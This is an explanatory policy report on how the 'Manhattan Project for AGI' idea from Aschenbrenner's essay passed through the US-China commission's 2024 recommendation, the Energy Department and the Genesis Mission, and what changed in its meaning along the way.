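On 25 September 2024 Ivanka Trump, who had been a White House adviser in her father's first term, shared the essay on social media and praised it. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a critique published that week, reported that the essay had taken "the AI policy bubble by storm". The critique accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but argued that the United States would gain more from cooperating with China, partly because AGI might be uncontrollable.

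Her post showed that a well-known person close to a future president had read the essay. Some people who feared a race thought this mattered more than anything a commission might recommend, because Trump values personal loyalty. But she held no position in the campaign, and it is not publicly known whether her father read it. His later statements, such as calling fears of human extinction a hoax, do not sound much like the essay.

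Her endorsement is therefore good evidence of the essay's reach but not of its effect on policy. It also came too late to explain much of the next case, because the commission's report included information only up to 11 October, 16 days after her post.

### The commission's first recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has advised Congress since 2000 on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, all 12 of its members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. They made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important, the first of which was about AGI.

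They asked Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose would be to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund broad, multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to items in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

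The Pentagon can give an order one of two priority ratings, DO or DX, under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which draws its authority from the Defense Production Act. If a supplier cannot otherwise deliver on time, it must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders before both. The Pentagon keeps the DX rating for a few programmes. In 2007, for example, it gave one to the armoured vehicles that protected American troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

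Suppose a factory can make ten large transformers a year and electricity companies have ordered all ten. If an AI data centre places a DX-rated order for four, the factory has to make those first, and the electricity companies wait longer for four of theirs. The data centre opens sooner, but the country gets no extra transformers. The rating also supplies no money, which would have to come from the contracts, although SpaceNews described it as giving AI programmes top priority for funding and resources.

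The rating would also have limited power. DX orders have equal priority with one another, so the more products the "ecosystem" includes, the less a rating helps any one buyer. The rating binds American suppliers, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design, according to the commission's own research. The Pentagon could move a favoured lab up Nvidia's list of customers, but it could not make TSMC produce more chips.

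### How it differs from The Project

| | The Project in *Situational Awareness* | The commission's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence, with a healthy lead over China | Racing to and acquiring AGI |
| Role of the labs | Merge, or work under government direction | Receive contracts lasting several years |
| Money | Trillions of dollars | No amount given |
| Secrecy | A secure site, vetted staff and guarded weights | Not mentioned |
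| Safety | Spend part of the lead on slowing down | Not mentioned |
| Allies | A coalition of democracies | Not mentioned |
| Date | 2027 or 2028 | None given |

The commission recommended a race to AGI without the security or the pause that Aschenbrenner thought it needed, and these omissions matter more than the shared name. Aschenbrenner wrote that failing to protect AGI research would be the national security establishment's "single greatest regret before the decade is out". Axios quoted the passage soon after he published it. If he is right about Chinese spying, a programme that funds faster research without protecting it would partly fund China's research too. The commission's request for a review of safety testing concerned consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

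The goal is also unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled a competent professional at everything would meet the first part but not the second, which describes superintelligence. The difference would matter to an official deciding whether a contractor had finished the job, or whether the government should start worrying about losing control.

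### Where the recommendation came from

The commission's research on AI mostly seems to predate the essay. Its chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), draws on a hearing held in February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner published. The recommendation on AGI seems to have come instead from a commissioner, Michael Kuiken. In an interview with Axios (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues, "when I put this idea on the table", that they should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead.

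Kuiken did not say in that interview where he got the idea. He could well have read the essay, which was hard to avoid in his field that summer, but his recommendation contains none of its unusual ideas. The strongest hint of influence is his focus on AGI, since the House task force's 2020 recommendation covered AI in general. Aschenbrenner did a lot to make the term AGI familiar outside the labs, but so did the labs, which had been telling officials for years that AGI was their goal. It is reasonable to think the essay made the recommendation easier to propose, but there is too little evidence to say it caused it.

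Kuiken explained the comparison by saying that the programme would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been contracts with industry. He is partly right. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the reactors and the plutonium. The commission left open who would own an AGI that a company built with public money, the question Aschenbrenner cared about most.

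When Axios asked about people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. That reply addresses who should control AGI, but not the possibility that nobody could.

Some critics thought the name was revealing, because the commission could have called for an Apollo programme instead. Apollo was also an expensive race against a rival, but NASA ran it in public and it did not produce a weapon. Kuiken thought both examples showed that the government can reach a difficult goal quickly by paying companies. The commission therefore used the analogy to mean spending and speed, without secrecy or state ownership.

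### The evidence for a race

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, supported the proposal to race by telling Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. He asked Helberg for comment but had received no reply by publication. Lovely argued that the commission had every reason to present such evidence but had not done so, and that Reuters had printed Helberg's claim without challenging it. He did not claim to know that China was not racing.

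The commission wrote that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success" across the key parts of the competition. In its technology chapter, it judged that China was unlikely to catch up on high-end AI chips at scale by itself, at least with existing technology. But it was concerned that the armed forces and intelligence agencies need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does. A country could therefore be far behind in total chips and still have enough for many military uses. That is a good reason to watch China's military AI closely, but it does not show that China is trying to build AGI.

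The chapter contained a precedent for a Chinese crash programme. The commission cited Project 596, the national effort that led to China's first atomic bomb test in 1964, as an early case of the state directing technology for fear of stronger foreign powers. It also blamed state direction for much waste in Chinese innovation, which may help to explain why it wanted the American programme to work through private companies, although it did not give this reason.

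Lovely also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Readers who shared his worry about a race thought this part of his critique was petty, because someone can confuse the names of two models and still be right about AGI. The mistakes aren't evidence of China's intentions, but they do suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, which is surprising for a report whose first recommendation was a national AI programme.

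Helberg's best defence would be that the evidence was secret. The commission received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex, so its members may have known more than they published. But Kuiken's later remarks suggest otherwise. At an event in May 2025, he said of China's AI companies, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and said Americans should always assume this (The Washington Times, 2025). This assumption is sensible for cautious planning, but it is a weak reason for an expensive race because no observation could count against it; even a poor Chinese model would be taken to mean that a better one was still hidden.

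### What Congress did with it

In February 2025 commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, but Axios reported that Congress was busy with the budget and predicted that work on specific legislation would pick up later. By December 2026 Congress had not set up any programme like the one the commission described.

Lawmakers did start to talk about AGI. After a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described members as showing "a level of situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable months before. The phrase, which may be a nod to Aschenbrenner, was the journalist's, not the lawmakers'. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that AGI was worth worrying about but drew a very different conclusion from the commission's, arguing that no AI, American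 or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe".

Sullivan said this kind of delay happens because Congress rarely acts on a complicated technology until after a real-world event, such as an attack or large job losses. He added that the Trump administration had made clear it did not want AI legislation. Private investors were already funding the companies, so a lawmaker could reasonably ask what public money would add.

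### The Energy Department's version

The executive branch adopted the phrase more enthusiastically. In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 federal sites where companies might build AI data centres, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the global race for AI dominance the next Manhattan Project. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* lists further remarks Wright made that July among the calls for a second Manhattan Project.

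The department could easily have made the comparison without Aschenbrenner. It inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, and both were on the list of 16 sites. It also wants a role in AI, which gives it an obvious reason to remind people of that history.

The department's plan and Aschenbrenner's essay overlap on electricity. He also wanted the United States to build power plants and data centres much faster, and he would probably have welcomed federal land for the purpose. But under the department's plan, companies would build the data centres and run them as businesses, while the government offered land, existing power connections and quicker permits. "Manhattan Project" here meant fast construction, without the secrecy of wartime Los Alamos.

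### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the order that came closest to making the analogy official. The administration described the Genesis Mission, which the order launched, as a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*). The order directs the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to work with technology companies and universities. Beaumont (2025) summarises the aim as turning government data into scientific discoveries.

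The Genesis Mission reverses some of the most important features of the Manhattan Project, which kept its knowledge secret and had a single product. The new programme is meant to let outside partners use data that the government has collected over decades, and it supports research in many fields. It uses AI as a tool for better science, whereas AI itself is the goal of The Project.

In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges, including building nuclear power plants faster and expanding the electricity grid. The labs joined as separate companies and continued to compete.

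The comparison to the Manhattan Project reflects a mood of urgency rather than the size of the effort. Federal agencies have committed about $5 billion to the mission, which would pay for less than three weeks of the Manhattan Project at its peak, by Aschenbrenner's estimate of what that project would cost today. A few billion dollars could still do a great deal for scientific computing.

The mission's design shows little sign of Aschenbrenner's influence. The mission could still make something like The Project easier to set up later, because it gives the frontier labs a working relationship with the department that the Gladstone report described as the most likely owner of a government AGI project. The department's laboratories also have guarded sites and staff with security clearances. But to use them this way, the government would first have to change the mission's purpose.

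### The Army and the retelling

Military writers have also taken up the theme. A paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington describes "a growing chorus of voices" in government and industry calling for a second Manhattan Project to secure American leadership in AI, and discusses what the Army could contribute. The Army ran the first project, under General Groves.

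The paper gives the commission's recommendation and Wright's remarks as its examples of that chorus. By then, writers could cite official sources for the phrase, so it could keep spreading even if no one remembered the essay. Each repetition makes Aschenbrenner's influence harder to measure. If he influenced Kuiken, he also indirectly influenced everyone who cites the commission; otherwise, the phrase could have spread through these sources without him.

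The meaning of the phrase also changed as it spread. CSIS writes that the commission had emphasised "a centralized, state-led effort" to coordinate the private sector. But the commission recommended contracts, money and priority in the supply chain, and did not require a central organisation. Kuiken said the commissioners had "sort of left" the method to the executive branch. The name probably misled CSIS, because people who hear "Manhattan Project" think of Groves and Los Alamos, and may assume the proposal includes something similar. CSIS's description is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to what the commission wrote.

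### The language of 2026

AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* argues that people who discuss AGI strategy lack a shared vocabulary. They switch between labels such as "Manhattan Project", "Apollo programme" and "CERN" (the European physics laboratory), each of which leaves out most of the details that matter. The criticism is fair, because two officials could both support a Manhattan Project for AI even if one wanted subsidised power stations and the other wanted to put every frontier lab under military guard.

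The same essay lists two main priorities for the United States, "building situational awareness" and preparing to coordinate with adversaries. Kokotajlo's group therefore pairs the phrase Aschenbrenner used as his title with a policy he called fanciful, so shared wording is weak evidence of shared aims.

By 2026 the commission's interests had shifted. In March its staff published *Two Loops*, which still used the 2024 definition of AGI but was mainly about Chinese factories. Free, openly available models need less computing power to use, so Chinese manufacturers can adopt them widely and collect data from their machines. That data helps improve the next generation of industrial AI. *Two Loops* warns that this could give China an advantage even if export controls succeed in limiting how it trains models. A crash programme to reach AGI first would do little about that problem.

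Most of the official versions had left out state ownership, but it returned to the discussion in 2026 with the debate over nationalising the labs. That debate grew out of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and worries about jobs and private power, and the commission had little influence on it. The White House's term "super intelligence", which sounds like Aschenbrenner's, covers a chatbot as well as a machine that could disarm a nuclear power, so an official can use it without sharing any of his expectations.

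The programme that the White House had compared to the Manhattan Project was working on nuclear power and the electricity grid. The government's controls on the AI labs in 2026 resembled The Project more closely, but they came from the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency in response to what particular models could do.
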